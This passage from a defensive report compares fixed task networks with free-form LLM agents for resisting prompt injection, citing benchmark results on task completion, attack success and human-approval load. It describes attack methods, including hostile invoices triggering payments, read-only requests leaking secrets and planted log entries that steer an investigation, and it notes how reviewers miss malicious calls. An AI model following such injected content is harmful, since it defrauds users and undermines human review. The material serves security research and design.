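Invoice handling suits a fixed network because the steps rarely change and the document supplies only values, such as the amount and the payee. *AutoDojo* calls such requests "param-open", meaning that the user states the action and outside content supplies the details.

Tracing an unfamiliar software fault is very different. As Xiang and colleagues point out, one failing test may lead to an off-by-one error in a boundary check, and another to a race condition, where the result depends on the timing of two processes. The first needs a small correction, but the second may require redesigning how the processes wait for each other. If each finding can lead to any of five further checks, an investigation of six checks has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible routes. A designer can allow them all with an open-ended step, but nobody can write the eventual patch in advance.

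Estimates of how many tasks a fixed plan can handle vary with the benchmark. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, which found that a predetermined program could do 81% of the tasks alone and the other 19% with a model to interpret text. None required new steps based on the content of the sites. By contrast, all 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require planning during the run. The choice of tasks can therefore make fixed plans look good or bad, and a company would learn more by sorting a month of its own requests by whether a fixed plan could handle them.

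### Requests outside the plan

*AgentDyn*'s tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily errands, and take 7.1 steps on average. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before checkout.

| Agent on *AgentDyn* | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o with DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
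| GPT-4o with Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Tool Filter chooses the permitted tools at the start and often excludes one that the agent needs later. Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection, uses no fixed plan.

Restrictions on untrusted data, as well as fixed steps, can prevent an agent from completing tasks. *Trident* (2026) introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, in 43 of which part of the plan depends on outside content. CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy on values blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. A task network with equally strict rules on values would probably have similar problems.

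Planning first can help an agent finish a task when the steps can be known in advance. Chow and colleagues built Baya, which writes a program for each request without seeing the live website. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7% for a ReAct agent that could use both a browser and programming interfaces, and 55.1% for one with only a browser. ProcLLM's network also raised task success. If a fixed library matched Baya's rate on the requests it covered and completed no others, it would need to cover about 86% of requests to match the better ReAct agent's 66.7%. Baya was slower, averaging 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for that agent.

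### Upkeep

Baya's results also depended on a lot of preparation. For each website, the researchers inspected the available operations by hand, documented their hidden rules and wrote browser scripts for missing operations. If they had overlooked an operation, Baya could not have added it during a run.

Tools also change after the library is written. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. In weekly tests of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

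New tool descriptions and additional tools are common, but neither affects a fixed binding that calls an existing tool by name. A withdrawn tool, however, disables every method that uses it until someone rewrites and reviews the method. At a withdrawal rate of 22.1%, only 47% of methods that use three tools would still have all three, assuming withdrawals are independent. A company that controls its own tools, or keeps to one version of each, can choose when to rewrite and review its methods.

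Free-form agents can read the new descriptions and adapt, but not perfectly. When Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 servers in realistic ways, task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Counting approvals

Most tests of defences report how many tasks an agent completes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this undervalues deterministic defences, which enforce their rules in code. Researchers usually require the defended agent to finish without help, then compare it with an undefended agent that makes payments and sends messages freely. Many companies would want a person to check those actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, uses read-only tools without asking but asks the user before making other calls. Researchers therefore score the undefended agent as if human approvals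 were unlimited, and they don't count how many it would need.

Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, count them with two measures. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in run τ that the security policy cannot clear, so that a person has to approve them. For n tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ:

HITL load = the sum of v(τᵢ) over the completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

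HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes two without approval and one with two approvals, and fails the last. Its HITL load is 2, its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@2 is 75%.

The team also built an agent, Prudentia, that plans to need fewer approvals. It extends FIDES, which hides untrusted results in variables but lets the planner open them. Once the planner has read untrusted text, a person must approve its later consequential calls, unless the call only sends data to people already entitled to read it. A FIDES planner doesn't know these policies and may open a variable needlessly. Prudentia makes three changes:

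1. The planner sees the policy for each tool and the labels on its data.
2. Before opening a variable, it uses a planning tool to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.
3. It can ask the user to endorse the contents, which makes them count as trusted. If no consequential call will follow, it can open the variable without asking.

If an email contains a to-do list of ten actions, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The following results are averages over five runs of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-5, without attacks.

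| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with information-flow checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited ones. It needed roughly one approval for every eleven completed tasks, while the basic agent needed three for every four. The method depends on a capable planner. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia had a higher approval load than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approvals (42.5% against 50.3%). It also uses far more text. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost an average of 3.9 cents, ten times as much as with the basic agent with information-flow checks.

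On WASP, a set of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

These measures assume that people approve only what they should. They also treat a call that passes the policy as needing no review. Kolluri and colleagues accept this only where attacks are concerned, because a policy check won't catch a model's misunderstanding. Endorsement is also risky, because if an eleventh action were hidden in the to-do list, one careless endorsement would authorise that too.

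With a fixed library, people do most of the approving when they review the methods. Suppose 80 out of 100 invoices follow method A, 15 follow method B and five follow method C. A free-form assistant that needed approval for every payment and message would ask 100 times. With the library, managers would see only the 15 invoices that method B sends them, provided the protections on values described earlier are in place.

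Fixed plans save this time only where people would otherwise check the agent's actions. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, an automation platform. Only 2.78% had a detectable human approval step before an external action. In 26.52%, the model's output could reach an external action with no detected control. A fixed network would add a safeguard to those workflows but wouldn't save anyone time.

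### What share of the rules code can enforce

Before a company accepts the drawbacks of a fixed network, it needs to know how many of its requirements a program could enforce. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied this for domain-specific agents, which have a limited range of tasks and tools. They took the written policies for an airline agent and an in-car assistant, and had language models generate a policy for a medical-records agent. They then judged whether ordinary code could enforce each requirement, and ran the agents with and without that code.

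| Benchmark, with GPT-5 | Enforceable requirements | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, without and with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| CAR-bench (in-car assistant) | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. By design, the guardrails prevented all violations of the rules they implemented. The gain in task success was statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but not for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the agent learns from the error message which rule it broke and can try something else. Guardrails seem to prevent few tasks from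 being completed when their author wrote them for the work the agent does, unlike LEANGUARD's read-only policy, which blocked changes that users had asked for.

The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, common sense and the order of a conversation. An airline agent, for example, should ask for details of the traveller before those of the trip. Hong and colleagues note that a designer could enforce that order by splitting the workflow into stages, much as a task network does.

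Their evidence supports few conclusions about general-purpose agents. They found agent-wide, checkable rules in five of the 25 safety and security benchmarks for domain-specific agents, but in none of the 55 for general-purpose agents.

### Free-form tools or written steps

Some argue that open-ended work needs free-form tool use, with defences that make injection unlikely rather than impossible. *AgentDyn* leans towards this view, describing safety training as possibly the more pragmatic choice. In the table above, Meta SecAlign completed 55% of tasks and CaMeL completed none, which supports this view on usefulness. Newer models also resist injection much better than the ones in that table.

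The weakness is that attackers can keep trying. If each hostile invoice had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 invoices would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one fraudulent payment. Attackers can also improve their wording. The 50% adaptive success rate in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* probably overstates the danger, because it comes from 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, but even a much lower rate would be unacceptable for large payments.

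The opposing view is that agents should do consequential work only when someone can write down the steps. Hong and colleagues come close to this when they argue that narrow agents can be useful in many settings where general-purpose ones remain too risky. Many companies already worked this way in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies, and 68% of the deployed agents it surveyed took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. The teams chose these limits mainly for reliability, and security was a lower priority.

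Applied strictly, this rule would require a person to handle every unfamiliar software fault, including the searching and reading that an agent could do with little risk. It is the better rule for payments but is too restrictive for investigating faults.

### Exploring freely, acting by the network

A mixed design applies each approach where it works best. The agent investigates in any order with read-only tools, and a fixed network governs every action with a lasting effect. For a software fault, it could work as follows:

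1. The agent searches logs, reads code and compares recent changes as it sees fit.
2. It proposes a named compound task with structured arguments, such as RollBack with a service and a version number.
3. The monitor checks the arguments against the company's deployment records.
4. The network previews the change, requests approval, deploys the chosen version and tests the service.

Engineers have asked for something similar. Conference slides published by USENIX (2025) propose an incident assistant that is read-only by default. Any change would need a preview, a reason, a link to a ticket and human confirmation. One company in *Measuring Agents in Production* already had agents that wrote bug reports for engineers but could not alter the live system.

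The design handles a rollback more easily than a new patch, because a patch is free-form code. The agent can write one in a sandbox, but its contents then have to pass the tests and satisfy the reviewer.

Letting an agent read freely is also risky, because a read-only request can carry a secret to an outside server, as the alphabet trick showed. In *Trident*'s tests with that model, one of 909 AgentDojo attacks succeeded. It asked the agent to visit a web page, which the policy allowed without approval. An investigating agent with access to confidential logs should therefore be unable to reach outside addresses.

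Hostile text can also mislead the investigation. Logs often record what strangers typed, so an attacker could plant an entry that blames a recent security fix. The agent might then propose rolling back the fix, and the network would carry out the approved steps in the right order.

A person may catch this, but only if the approval request shows more than the agent's own summary. In *Trident*, the planner never reads untrusted text. A separate model reads it and returns answers from a limited set, such as which of three known suppliers sent an invoice. On ReplanInject, the system completed 54–74% of tasks under attack and asked for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, but 3.4–4.8% did when the user approved everything. Only 5.7–8.8% of requests showed such a call, so a reviewer used to approving legitimate requests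 could easily miss one.
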